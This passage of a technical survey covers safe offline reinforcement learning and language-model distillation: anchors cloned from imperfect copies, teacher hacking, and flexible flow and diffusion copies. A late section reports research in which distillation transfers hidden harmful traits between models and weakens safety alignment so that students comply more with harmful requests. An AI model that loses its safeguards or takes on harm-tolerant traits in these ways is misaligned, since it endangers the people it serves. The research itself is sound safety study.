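| SPIBB, true baseline | 2.85 (92.8%) | 3.34 (99.2%) |
| SPIBB, neural copy | 2.29 (58.2%) | 2.97 (97.3%) |
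| SPIBB, count-based copy | 2.23 (51.4%) | 2.75 (93.0%) |
| Soft-SPIBB, true baseline | 2.99 (99.0%) | 3.54 (100%) |
| Soft-SPIBB, neural copy | 2.48 (76.0%) | 3.30 (99.6%) |
| Soft-SPIBB, count-based copy | 2.66 (78.5%) | 3.45 (98.0%) |

Optimization made up for part of the copy's shortfall. With 3,000 transitions, the neural copy scored 0.80 less than the trusted policy, but Soft-SPIBB scored only 0.51 less when anchored to the copy instead of the trusted policy. With 10,000 transitions, these gaps were 0.39 and 0.24. Having an anchor at all mattered far more than having the exact trusted policy as the anchor. Double-DQN, a standard algorithm with no anchor, averaged −0.77 on the smaller datasets and 0.25 on the larger ones.

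A copy's own score was a poor predictor of how well it worked as an anchor. On its own, the count-based copy performed worse than the neural copy, but Soft-SPIBB scored higher on average when anchored to the count-based copy. The count-based anchor was also riskier. With 10,000 transitions, 99% of runs scored above 2.09 with the count-based copy and above 2.47 with the neural one.

Beating the trusted policy on average does not make an improvement safe, because individual policies can still fall short. With 3,000 transitions, 24% of the Soft-SPIBB policies anchored to the neural copy failed to beat the trusted policy's average, compared with 1% when the algorithm had the true baseline.

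### Repairing the copy or deferring to people

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) removes dangerous actions from a count-based copy before running SPIBB. The method uses the data to calculate a range of plausible probabilities for each transition, then finds each action's worst-case chance of failing to reach a target state safely, assuming the best possible actions afterwards. If this chance is above a threshold, the method deletes the action and shares its probability equally among the remaining ones. It can therefore correct excess probability that the copy gives to dangerous actions, including some of the random behaviour in unrecorded states.

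Galesloot and colleagues tested the filter on four simulated tasks, with 1,000 runs per experiment, and gains were largest with small datasets. In a simplified Pacman game with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of runs with the filter scored higher than the average run without it. However, the method requires knowing which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. The policies that produced the data also chose actions at random at least half the time, so the filter corrected the trusted policy as well as the copy. Because every experiment used an estimated baseline, the results don't show how much of the gain came from each correction.

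An imperfect copy can also make a learner too cautious. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) reports that its method appeared safe in the more restricted tests but scored poorly, and attributes the low scores to errors in estimating the behaviour policy.

Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, avoid the copy altogether. Their algorithm recommends an action only if the data contain at least N∧ examples of it and its estimated value is at least as high as that of the trusted policy's usual behaviour. Everywhere else, it hands the decision back to whoever was making it before. The tolerated loss is

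(V_max/(1 − γ))·√(log(C/δ)/N∧),

where C is the number of state–action pairs with at least N∧ examples. There is no term for errors in a copy. In the earlier 50-state example, with V_max = 10 and δ = 0.05, a tolerated loss of 1 requires at most 83,000 examples per pair. SPIBB would need about 14 million, ignoring any estimated improvement, even with the true baseline.

In a grid-world test, Sharma and colleagues found that SPIBB's worst runs deteriorated when they replaced the true baseline with an estimate. Simão and colleagues also found the damage in the worst runs when datasets were small. On intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure, the new algorithm was the only one tested whose estimated value exceeded that of the clinicians' own decisions, and it left more than 95% of decisions to the clinicians. Its value was estimated from past records, not measured in a trial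 with patients.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) applies a similar idea to choices between two options. When the learner abstains, the baseline makes the choice. The learner adopts the combined policy only if a statistical test indicates an improvement. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the method kept its error rate at or below the 5% target. Abstaining is practical when the clinicians or the old system can still make the decisions, but if only their records remain, the fallback has to be a copy learned from those records.

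## Copies of mixed behaviour in offline reinforcement learning

The data used to copy a policy often comes from several sources, such as drivers with different habits or successive versions of a controller. The trusted policy is then a mixture, and a copy whose action distribution has a single peak can average the sources' actions into behaviour that none of them showed. Researchers have tried more flexible copies, anchors cloned from only the better records, and methods that need no copy.

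### An average that nobody chose

In the earlier racing example, suppose half the recorded drivers steer left around the obstacle, at about −1 on some scale, and half steer right, at about +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Nobody drives straight ahead, at 0. If the copy is a single Gaussian fitted by maximum likelihood, it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.1²), about 1.005. Its most likely action is therefore straight ahead, which is 1.6 times as likely as either −1 or +1. The copy puts 71% of its probability on actions more than 0.3 away from both −1 and +1, which the drivers took only 0.3% of the time.

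A penalty for diverging from this copy favours the wrong action. The next table compares two tuned policies, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its last column uses a copy whose standard deviation is fixed at 0.1.

| Tuned policy | KL from the drivers | KL from the fitted Gaussian | KL from the fixed-width Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers left | 0.7 nats | 2.3 nats | 50 nats |
| Drives straight ahead | 43 nats | 1.8 nats | 0 nats |

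A penalty based on the drivers' real behaviour would almost rule out driving straight ahead, but both copies give it the lower penalty. An accurate reward for avoiding the crash could easily outweigh the gap of 0.5 nats in the third column. But an offline learner has no record of anyone driving straight ahead, so its value estimate for that action is a guess. The last column also shows that a single-peaked copy can make good recorded behaviour look unfamiliar, a problem that Dong, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

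Dropping the separate copy does not necessarily prevent this averaging. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced TD3+BC, which adds a cloning term to TD3, a standard actor–critic algorithm. TD3+BC maximizes the estimated value of the policy's action minus a penalty for its squared distance from the recorded action. It matched many methods that were more complicated, with less than half the computation, and it does not need a separately trained clone, which could be inaccurate. But its policy chooses one action per state, and the penalty favours driving straight ahead, whose average squared distance from the drivers' actions is 1.01, over steering left, for which it is 2.01.

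### Accurate copies of bad behaviour

A perfect copy of mixed behaviour can still be a poor anchor. Suppose half the drivers steer left and half steer right, into a ditch. An accurate copy gives each direction a probability of 50%, so a policy that always steers left has a KL divergence from the copy of ln 2, or 0.7 nats. If only one driver in a hundred had steered left, the divergence would be ln 100, or 4.6 nats. A better model of the drivers cannot reduce this penalty, because it comes from how they steered. Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, object to behaviour constraints partly for this reason. Their method estimates the value of the recorded behaviour and improves on it only once, when the policy is deployed.

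Hu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much the quality of the anchor matters. They used four datasets from two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. They ranked the episodes by total reward, took the top, middle and bottom 5% of the data, and trained a clone on each part for 500,000 steps. They then ran TD3 on the full dataset for a million steps, penalizing the squared distance between the policy's action and the clone's action rather than the recorded action.

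The policy anchored to the top clone beat the one anchored to the bottom clone on all four datasets. Every tuned policy roughly matched or beat its anchor. Hu and colleagues show these results as learning curves, without a table of final scores. For comparison, ordinary TD3+BC, which uses all the recorded actions, scored 60.9 and 98.0 on the two Hopper datasets and 81.8 and 110.1 on the two Walker2d datasets, on a scale where 100 is expert performance.

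The three clones had the same amount of data, so a shortage for the bottom clone cannot explain the difference. But the best episodes may have come from fewer policies, which would make them easier to copy, and the experiment does not separate this effect from that of better behaviour. The penalty's strength was also the same throughout, and a weaker penalty might have reduced the harm from a bad anchor. On the Hopper dataset where TD3+BC scored 60.9, weakening its penalty by a factor of eight raised the score to 88.5.

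### Cloning only the better actions

Ranking whole episodes wastes good decisions in bad episodes. Siegel, Springenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Keep Doing What Worked*, therefore filter shorter stretches of behaviour. Their anchor, the advantage-weighted behaviour model (ABM), maximizes the sum over the data of

f(R − V(s))·log anchor(a|s),

where R is the return estimated from the recorded stretch, V(s) is the estimated value of the current policy, and f is 1 if the difference is zero or more and 0 otherwise. At first the current policy is poor and nearly all the data pass the filter. As the policy improves, the filter becomes stricter.

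Siegel and colleagues compared ABM with an ordinary clone on data from five earlier training runs per task. On a hopping task, some of these runs had learned an inferior way of jumping, so the data contained conflicting behaviours. The ordinary clone spread its probability too broadly across them, and only the policies anchored to ABM succeeded. The same thing happened with a simulated robot arm that had learned seven block-handling tasks, because the movements for stacking conflict with those for lifting.

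They also used ABM on a real arm whose original training had taken more than 200 hours. The arm relearned all seven tasks from the logs in under 12 hours and performed about as well as before. This shows that ABM is practical, but they did not run the ordinary clone on the real robot, so it does not show that filtering was necessary. *Behavioral Priors and Dynamics Models* (2021) also found that weighting the clone by advantage made training more stable and improved the resulting policy.

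The filter depends on value estimates, which brings back some of the risk that the anchor was meant to reduce. Prudencio and colleagues note that good behaviour is hard to tell from lucky behaviour when outcomes are random. Suppose one action always earns 0.5, while another earns 1 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise. If the estimated value of the state is 0.51 instead of 0.5, the filter discards every example of the first action and keeps the second action's successes, so the anchor copies the worse action.

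### More flexible copies

If the averaging comes from using a single-peaked model, a model with several peaks should remove it. A mixture of two Gaussians would fit the drivers almost perfectly, but someone has to choose the number of peaks. Diffusion and flow models can represent several peaks without anyone choosing the number.

*Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chae, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of copy on artificial data with four separate clusters of actions. The single Gaussian peaked in the middle, where the true density was almost zero. A variational autoencoder, which generates actions from a compressed code, found all four clusters but also produced many actions outside them. A diffusion model sampled well with 50 steps and less well with 10, and the usual estimate of its density barely separated the clusters. A flow model with 10 steps sampled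 and estimated the density well. A KL penalty uses the copy's probabilities, which may be misleading even when the copy generates realistic actions.

Flexible copies need more computation. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, a thousand updates took 7.4 seconds with TD3+BC and 39.8 with Diffusion-QL, which trains a diffusion policy to maximize value. The longer calculation also makes training less stable, because the gradient of the value must pass back through every step that produced the action. *Score Regularized Policy Optimization through Diffusion Behavior* (2023) avoids this backpropagation by training a simpler policy and using the diffusion copy only to compute which direction makes that policy's action more likely under the data.

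Park, Li and Levine (2025), in *Flow Q-Learning*, also separate the copy from the policy that maximizes value. Their method, FQL, trains a flow model only to clone the data. A second network, the actor, turns noise into an action in a single step and maximizes

Q(s, actor(s,z)) − λ·‖actor(s,z) − copy(s,z)‖²,

where Q is the estimated value and both networks receive the same noise z. The penalty is an upper limit on the squared Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. *One-Step Flow Q-Learning* (2025) goes further and trains the one-step policy directly on the cloning loss, without a separate flow model.

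A distance of this kind penalizes the middle very differently from KL. Suppose the flow copy is perfect, and ignore the small spread around −1 and +1. An actor that keeps both directions has no penalty. One that always drives straight ahead has a penalty of λ, since every action has moved by 1. One that always steers left has a penalty of 2λ, since half the actions have moved by 2. Unlike the single-Gaussian actor, this one can keep both directions and improve each slightly, so nothing in its design pushes it toward the middle. But if the value network overestimates the value of driving straight ahead, the penalty does little to keep the actor from choosing it, even with a perfect copy.

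### Requiring only that an action be plausible

Support constraints ask whether an action is plausible under the data, regardless of how common it is. SPIBB's minimum count is one version for small problems. With continuous actions, the learner needs an estimate of the density, which usually comes from a copy. Chae and colleagues lower the estimated value of the policy's actions in proportion to

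max(0, 1 − copy(a|s)/ε).

This weight is zero for any action whose density is at least ε. If one driver in a hundred steers left and that is enough to pass the threshold, always steering left has no penalty, whereas under KL the penalty would be 4.6 nats. Chae and colleagues combine this with a weak version of the FQL penalty. They argue that a distance penalty alone works badly when good actions are rare, because a strong one makes the actor imitate the common, mediocre actions and a weak one lets it drift towards actions outside the data whose value is overestimated.

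However, a support constraint doesn't limit how common a plausible action can become, and optimization can exploit any excess probability that passes the threshold. The choice of threshold is therefore very important. Chae and colleagues set it from the densities that the copy gives to recorded actions, using either the lowest in the whole dataset or a value calculated for each batch. The copy's shape matters too. The single-Gaussian copy of the drivers gives going straight ahead a higher density than going left or right, so no threshold could exclude going straight while allowing the other two.

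In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Soft Behavior Regularization*, Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2021) use a softer constraint, which keeps the average log density of the policy's actions under a clone above a minimum. They also argue that an equally strong penalty in every state is too restrictive, and relax it in states that the new policy visits often. Their constraint still favours common actions over rare ones because it uses the log density.

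### Constraints without an explicit copy

Weighted regression trains the policy on recorded actions and gives more weight to the better ones. Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *AWAC*, derive it from the closed-form solution π*, with the advantage A in place of the reward. Minimizing KL(π||π*) requires the behaviour policy's probability for each new action. Minimizing KL(π*||π) instead requires only an average over recorded actions, so AWAC maximizes the average over the data of

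exp(A(s,a)/λ)·log π(a|s).

Fitting the policy directly to the logged actions, with each weighted by exp(advantage/λ), requires no separate copy of the behaviour policy. However, a policy that is a single Gaussian can still average conflicting actions. Suppose half the drivers in the data steer left (−1), half steer right (+1), and steering left has an advantage 1 higher. At λ = 1, the examples of steering left get 73% of the weight, and the policy's mean is −0.46, an action no driver took. At λ = 0.25, they get 98% of the weight and the mean is −0.96.

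When λ is small, only a few examples have much influence. If 10 actions out of 1,000 have an advantage 5 higher than the rest, then at λ = 1 the weighted data are equivalent to only about 28 equally weighted examples. Park and colleagues cite this loss of effective data as one reason weighted regression is among the weakest ways to turn value estimates into a policy.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) also avoids unrecorded actions when estimating values. It estimates a high expectile of the values of recorded actions, using a squared error that weights underestimates more heavily than overestimates. If two recorded actions are equally common and have values 0 and 1, the 0.9 expectile is 0.9, close to the maximum. IQL then learns a policy from the recorded actions with high advantages. Using only recorded actions protects against extrapolation, but the expectile can understate the value of the best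 ones.

Nair and colleagues developed AWAC because explicit copies of the behaviour policy seemed to cause problems when a policy trained offline continued to learn online. They tested this on HalfCheetah, starting from 15 expert demonstrations and 100 weaker episodes. BEAR, an offline method with an explicit behaviour model, started well but improved very slowly with new experience. Loosening its constraint caused an initial drop in performance instead. The log likelihood of the data under the fitted behaviour models fell as new episodes arrived. Nair and colleagues suggest that the models fit the growing mixture of old and new behaviour poorly, which made the constraint too strict.

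The falling likelihood is weaker evidence of worse copying than it seems. Data from many successive policies are more varied than data from a few, so even a perfect model would give them a lower average log likelihood. Separating the two effects would require the true probabilities under the policies that produced the data. Those policies were networks in this experiment, so the comparison was possible in principle for the episodes they generated.

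The performance results are stronger. Nair and colleagues gave several methods 25 human demonstrations and 500 cloned episodes for each of three tasks with a simulated hand. AWAC learned to rotate a pen in the equivalent of 20 minutes' practice, and most earlier methods failed on the two harder tasks. AWAC also clearly outperformed ABM, though the explicit copy is not the only difference between them. The best methods with explicit copies sometimes matched AWAC on easier locomotion tasks. Rudner and colleagues' Gaussian-process anchor later beat AWAC on the door task, so a well-made explicit copy can work better.

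### Flow anchors and implicit constraints in recent benchmarks

Park and colleagues tested FQL and nine other methods on up to 73 simulated tasks, many of which allow several solutions. The table gives average scores for six of these methods. The column for OGBench, a benchmark of robot movement and manipulation, averages ten groups of five tasks. ReBRAC, from *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), is TD3+BC with several newer design choices.

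| Method | How it uses the recorded behaviour | OGBench, 50 tasks | Moving two cubes | Giant ant maze | Adroit hand, 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FQL | One-step actor anchored to a flow copy | 44 | 29 | 9 | 52 |
| ReBRAC | Cloning penalty on recorded actions, single-peaked actor | 31 | 12 | 26 | 59 |
| IFQL | Best of several actions sampled from a flow copy | 30 | 14 | 3 | 52 |
| FBRAC | Cloning penalty on recorded actions, flow actor | 29 | 15 | 4 | 50 |
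| IQL | Implicit constraint, single-peaked actor | 23 | 7 | 4 | 53 |
| FAWAC | Weighted regression, flow actor | 16 | 5 | 0 | 48 |

The fairest comparison is between FQL, FBRAC and FAWAC, which share the same code and network design and differ only in how they train the policy. FQL, which uses an explicit anchor, scored nearly three times as high as FAWAC, which uses weighted regression. FAWAC also had a flow actor, so a flexible policy alone was not enough to score well. ReBRAC did as well on average as two of the flow methods, and clearly beat FQL on the giant maze and the hand tasks. Park and colleagues tuned each method with a similar budget, but FQL needed a different penalty strength for each environment.

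Implementation can matter as much as the type of constraint. On six older maze tasks, Hu and colleagues report averages of 27 for TD3+BC, 63 for IQL and 75 for Diffusion-QL. ReBRAC uses the same basic constraint as TD3+BC, yet on the corresponding tasks Park and colleagues report an average of 78 for ReBRAC and 57 for IQL. The two comparisons may use different versions of the tasks, but that is unlikely to explain why this constraint scored far below IQL in one and far above it in the other.

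FQL's results also complicate AWAC's argument against using explicit copies online. Park and colleagues continued training on 15 tasks, adding new experience to the dataset and updating the flow copy along with everything else. FQL performed best overall, ahead of IQL and two methods designed for this setting. Explicit copies can therefore work with new data, at least when the model is flexible and the amount of online training is modest.

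*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues for leaving the copy unchanged. The method samples N actions from a frozen flow copy and takes the one with the highest estimated value. On 30 goal-reaching tasks from OGBench, using IQL's value estimates this way gave an average success rate of 68.5%, compared with 47.9% when the actor was trained on them. The method also limits how much rare actions can be amplified, whether good or unwanted, because no action can become more than N times as likely as it is under the copy. With N = 32, an unwanted action with a probability of 0.1% under the copy can reach at most 3.2%, whereas it reached 96% in the earlier KL example.

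Lin and colleagues also measured how often trained policies acted outside the region containing 95% of a diffusion clone's actions. A policy trained only by cloning did so 6.8% of the time, one that maximized value with a cloning penalty did so 16.8% of the time, and one trained by weighted regression did so 31.3% of the time. An implicit constraint such as weighted regression can therefore let a policy leave a copy's usual behaviour more often than an explicit penalty does. Some of these departures may be useful, because weighted regression is meant to make good recorded actions more common, and such actions can be among the clone's rarest 5%.

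## Distillation from an imperfect teacher

A developer with full access to a teacher model can look up the probability it assigns to any token in any text, which makes the teacher easier to copy than recorded behaviour. This access doesn't correct the teacher's errors, and the teacher is often an imperfect copy of human writers or of a larger model.

### Forward and reverse distillation

Forward distillation minimizes KL(teacher||student), the same direction as behaviour cloning, so it mainly penalizes the student for giving too little probability to outputs that are likely under the teacher. Reverse distillation minimizes KL(student||teacher) and mainly penalizes the student for giving too much probability to outputs that are unlikely under the teacher. Both losses measure error relative to the teacher, so neither penalizes a mistake that the two models share.

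The developer also chooses the text on which to compare the models. Offline distillation uses a fixed set of responses, usually from the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the responses and the teacher assigns probabilities to their tokens. This trains the student to continue after its own mistakes, which might never appear in the teacher's responses.

Developers usually pair forward KL with the teacher's text and reverse KL with the student's. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, tested all four combinations by distilling 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into a 1-billion-parameter student on three reasoning tasks. Average accuracy with forward KL was 71% to 73% across both kinds of text and both learning rates tested, while with reverse KL it ranged from 35% to 72%. Student-written text helped on harder versions of an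 arithmetic puzzle, but this advantage did not reliably persist after later reinforcement learning.

### The teacher as the anchor

Reverse-KL distillation on the student's own text is KL-regularized optimization with zero reward. With the teacher as the anchor, the objective E[r] − λ·KL(student||teacher) reduces to the penalty, and the best student is an exact copy of the teacher. Adding a task reward turns this into ordinary anchored fine-tuning. Where the teacher assigns too little or too much probability, it then distorts the result just as a clone would.

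Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show that the same objective also fits a different anchor. For any reference policy, ref,

−KL(student||teacher) = E_student[log(teacher/ref)] − KL(student||ref).

Distillation is therefore also reinforcement learning with λ = 1, in which the reward for a token is the log ratio between the teacher and the reference. Yang and colleagues multiply this reward by a factor s. (They write it as λ, although it acts as 1/λ in the usual objective.) Rearranged around the teacher, the new objective is

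(s − 1)·E_student[log(teacher/ref)] − KL(student||teacher).

At s = 1 the reward disappears and only distillation is left. The general solution, which *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) gives with its normalizing constant Z, is

student(a) = teacher(a)^s · ref(a)^(1−s) / Z.

When s is above 1, the student exaggerates the differences between the teacher and the reference, including those that are errors. Suppose there are two actions, and the unwanted one has a probability of 0.1% under the reference and 1% under the teacher. The student takes it 1% of the time at s = 1, 1.8% at s = 1.25 and 3.1% at s = 1.5.

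Practical training only approximates this objective. Each update treats the text written so far as fixed and scores the next token by its immediate log ratio, so it doesn't account for whether that token leads to text where the teacher gives poor guidance.

### Teacher hacking

In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) asked whether a student can keep getting closer to its teacher while moving away from the behaviour that the teacher imitates. They call this teacher hacking, by analogy with reward overoptimization. Like LeBrun and colleagues, they used a language model with known probabilities in place of human writers. Their "oracle" was the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL. The oracle is the trusted policy, the teacher is a copy of it, and the student is a copy of the teacher.

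The oracle first wrote responses to real prompts, and both the teacher and the student trained on them. The student then learned to match the teacher's full distribution over next tokens on a larger set of prompts. In the main experiment, on summarizing news articles, the teacher had 800 million parameters, the student had 250 million, and there were 200,000 prompts for distillation. (The main text gives 25,000 oracle examples for the earlier stage, but the appendix gives 100,000.) On held-out prompts, Tiapkin and colleagues tracked two distances, each summed over the tokens of a response:

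proxy distance = KL(teacher||student),

golden distance = KL(oracle||student).

The student trained for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, on one fixed teacher response per prompt. The proxy distance kept falling, from roughly 13 nats to 9 in the main plot. The golden distance fell to about 18.8 nats and then rose again by up to 1 nat, so plotting one distance against the other gives a U-shaped curve. When either the teacher or the student generated fresh responses throughout training, both distances kept falling and the golden distance reached about 17 nats. The improvement missed by reusing fixed data, about 1.8 nats, was therefore larger than the later rise.

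The next table shows how the data affected summarization.

| Training data | Proxy distance | Golden distance |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed response per prompt | Keeps falling | Falls, then rises |
| Fresh responses from the teacher or student | Falls further, along a steady curve | Keeps falling |
| Half or a fifth of the prompts, same number of fixed responses | Almost the same as with all the prompts | Worse than with all the prompts |
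| Two or three fixed responses per prompt | Better than with one | Better than with one |

Mixing in fresh data also worked. When the current student generated 10% of the batches, the golden distance levelled off instead of rising, and at 50% the effect disappeared. Training on fixed data for only one to three epochs was also safe. Tiapkin and colleagues found the same contrast between fixed and fresh data in translation and instruction following, and with forward KL, reverse KL and a symmetric alternative. Prompt diversity made almost no difference in translation, perhaps because the sentences were already short and similar.

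In ordinary overfitting, a student improves on its training data but gets worse at matching the teacher on new prompts, whereas in teacher hacking it keeps getting better at matching the teacher on new prompts while moving further from the oracle. In one experiment, the 800-million-parameter teacher trained a 77-million-parameter student on fixed data, and the student's distance from the teacher on new prompts (the proxy distance) also rose slightly, which indicates overfitting.

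The two problems may still share a cause. The teacher was the same with fixed and fresh data, so its errors alone cannot explain the rise in golden distance. Repeated training on one sample of the teacher's responses probably taught the student peculiarities of that sample. Fresh data avoids this, but a student that matched the teacher perfectly would still be as far from the oracle as the teacher.

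Golden distance can in principle follow a U-shaped curve even with unlimited data. Suppose the oracle takes an action 50% of the time and the teacher takes it 70% of the time. A student that moves from 30% to 50% to 70% gets steadily closer to the teacher, with proxy distances of 0.34, 0.08 and 0 nats, but its golden distance falls from 0.09 to 0 and then rises back to 0.09.

With fresh data, the proxy distance followed a power law, which is a straight line on a log-log plot. With fixed data, it departed from this line at about the time teacher hacking began. Developers can look for this warning sign without an oracle, but it is incomplete, because using fewer prompts increased the golden distance while barely changing the proxy distance.

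The experiments used student and teacher models with under a billion parameters, and measured distances between distributions, not the quality of the summaries. They show that the effect exists, but a rise of 1 nat over a whole summary could be hard for a reader to notice.

### When the teacher's scores favour bad responses

A teacher that writes good answers may still be bad at scoring other models' answers. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 responses per prompt from each student and compared those that ended in right answers with those that ended in wrong ones. For each response, they added up log(student/teacher) over the tokens. A lower total means a smaller penalty in reverse distillation.

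On mathematics, the wrong response had the lower total for 22% to 39% of prompts. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the share was 60% when an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored a 1.7-billion-parameter student, and 66% when the teacher had 32 billion parameters, so using a larger teacher did not fix the problem. These figures are not the teacher's own error rates, because the total also depends on the student's probabilities and tends to grow with the length of the response. A short wrong answer can therefore have a lower total than a long correct one.

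Training on such scores can make a student's responses overlong and repetitive, as Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) show in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*. They used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student that had only been through pretraining and wrote fresh responses throughout the training. By the end, 99.4% of the student's responses to competition problems hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. Of the teacher's own responses, 2.1% hit the limit and none were severely repetitive.

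Even before training, the student responses that the teacher scored highest were unusually long and repetitive, probably because repetition is easy to predict once it has started. As with the silent agent that Cohen and colleagues trained, optimization led to text that the anchor was unlikely to start but likely to continue.

This qualifies the result that fresh data prevents teacher hacking. Tiapkin and colleagues had trained their student on oracle responses before distillation. When Cui and colleagues took a similar step, starting from a student already trained on worked solutions, the student never collapsed into repetition, and its average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks reached 16.4%, compared with 10.2% in the collapsed run. Part of that gain comes from starting with a better student. With the original student, ignoring responses that hit the length limit raised accuracy to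 13.2%.

*How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) proposes training teachers to continue from students' partly finished reasoning, because solving a problem from scratch is a different skill. Other methods use a task reward to decide when to trust the teacher. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) drops responses for which the teacher's total score conflicts with a check of the final answer. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) gives a teacher's action a negative weight if it would lower the student's expected reward. Both methods need a reward that is more reliable than the teacher. Reusing the teacher's saved scores takes less compute than generating new ones, but *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) warns that it makes the teacher's errors persist throughout training.

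### Students that outperform their teachers

Spigler (2024), in *Proximal Policy Distillation* (PPD), tested how much a task reward helps when the teacher is bad. He added random noise to the weights of game-playing networks and used the damaged networks as teachers. Two of the methods he compared only distill the teacher, one on game states the teacher reaches and the other on states the student reaches. PPD, his own method, uses the student's states and combines the game's reward with a penalty of λ·KL(teacher||student). The table gives scores as a fraction of the undamaged teacher's.

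| Games | Damaged teacher | Distillation only, teacher's states | Distillation only, student's states | Distillation plus reward (PPD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Atari games | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Four Procgen games | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The students that used the reward recovered some of the lost performance but stayed well below the original, because the penalty kept them close to a poor teacher. The Atari estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 0.30 to 0.64 for distillation on the student's states and 0.48 to 0.80 for PPD. No student was trained on reward alone, so the comparison does not show whether a damaged teacher was better than none. Random noise may be easier to overcome than the systematic errors of a model trained by imitation, and the reward here was the true game score.

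Yang and colleagues trained students that beat good teachers, even though the students received no task reward during distillation. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on code, then distilled these teachers back into the original model. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Mathematics, 4 benchmarks | Code, 3 benchmarks |
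|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher for that subject | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Student of one teacher, s = 1 | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| Student of one teacher, s = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 |
| Student of both teachers, s = 1 | 46.4 | 60.6 |
| Student of both teachers, s = 1.25 | 47.7 | 62.0 |

Ordinary distillation roughly matched the teachers, and extrapolating slightly beyond them gave better results. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics teacher only to 46.9%, so extra training alone does not explain the gain. Raising s to 1.5 could make training unstable and lower accuracy, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the student exploiting tokens with misleadingly large log ratios. Extrapolation also did not close the gap to a much larger teacher. A 4-billion-parameter student reached 45.3% in mathematics, while its 30-billion-parameter teacher scored 59.7%.

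Distillation can raise a student's accuracy without giving it new abilities. In two settings where ordinary distillation worked well, Cui and colleagues looked for competition problems that only the distilled student could solve. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem from the original student and checked the solutions by hand. The original solved 73 problems at least once, and the distilled students solved 65 and 63, all of them among those 73. Distillation had made correct answers much more frequent, but only on problems the original could already solve. One would expect this from an anchored method that reweights what a student already does.

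### Traits and lost safeguards

A student can also inherit behaviour unrelated to its training task. In subliminal learning, a teacher passes on a trait through data that contain no visible sign of it. For instance, a student trained on number sequences from a teacher that prefers owls can come to prefer owls too. This happens mainly when the teacher and student come from the same base model.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, found a related effect between different model families. They trained two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one more willing than the other to risk harming people for a business goal. Both versions answered science and mathematics questions, and only correct answers to questions that every version could solve were kept. Tang and Yen then trained smaller models on these answers and tested them on decisions in which a business goal conflicted with human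 safety. A Qwen2.5 student avoided harm 59% of the time after learning from the more cautious teacher and 31% after learning from the other. For an IBM Granite student, the figures were 52% and 28%. The effect was weaker and less consistent with Mistral teachers.

About 2% of the tokens accounted for a substantial part of the difference. At these positions the two teachers would have chosen different tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving these tokens out of training reduced the gap from 28 percentage points to 20 for the Qwen student and from 23 to 10 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random tokens did not consistently reduce it.

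On-policy distillation does not prevent such transfer. When Tang and Yen's students wrote all the answers and the teachers only scored them, gaps of 7 and 9 points remained. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to give harmful responses, then used it to train students that started from the same model, on harmless prompts. Harmful behaviour spread more strongly through the teacher's scores than through training on its text, though an aligned teacher could reverse the damage. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found a measurable preference for a target animal after only 5,024 student-written samples. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits can also pass through a judge's scores in ordinary reinforcement learning.

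Distillation can weaken safeguards even without a harmful teacher. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distilling harmless tasks made students more likely to comply with harmful requests. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (Shubham, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) addresses similar losses in truthfulness and ethical judgement. Its repair method improved a measure of ethical judgement by 5% to 9% and a measure of truthfulness by 2% to 5%, while worsening text prediction by at most 1.6%.

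Such changes matter more if the student is later used as an anchor. Suppose a model complies with a dangerous request 1% of the time before distillation and 40% afterwards. If a flawed reward then scores compliance 1 point higher than refusal, fine-tuning at λ = 1 raises compliance to 2.7% with the original model as the anchor and to 64% with the distilled one.

### Errors over successive copies

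If a developer distils a teacher and then fine-tunes the student with the student's earlier version as the anchor, the earlier identity for a single copy gains another term:

KL(tuned||trusted) = KL(tuned||student) + E_tuned[log(student/teacher)] + E_tuned[log(teacher/trusted)].

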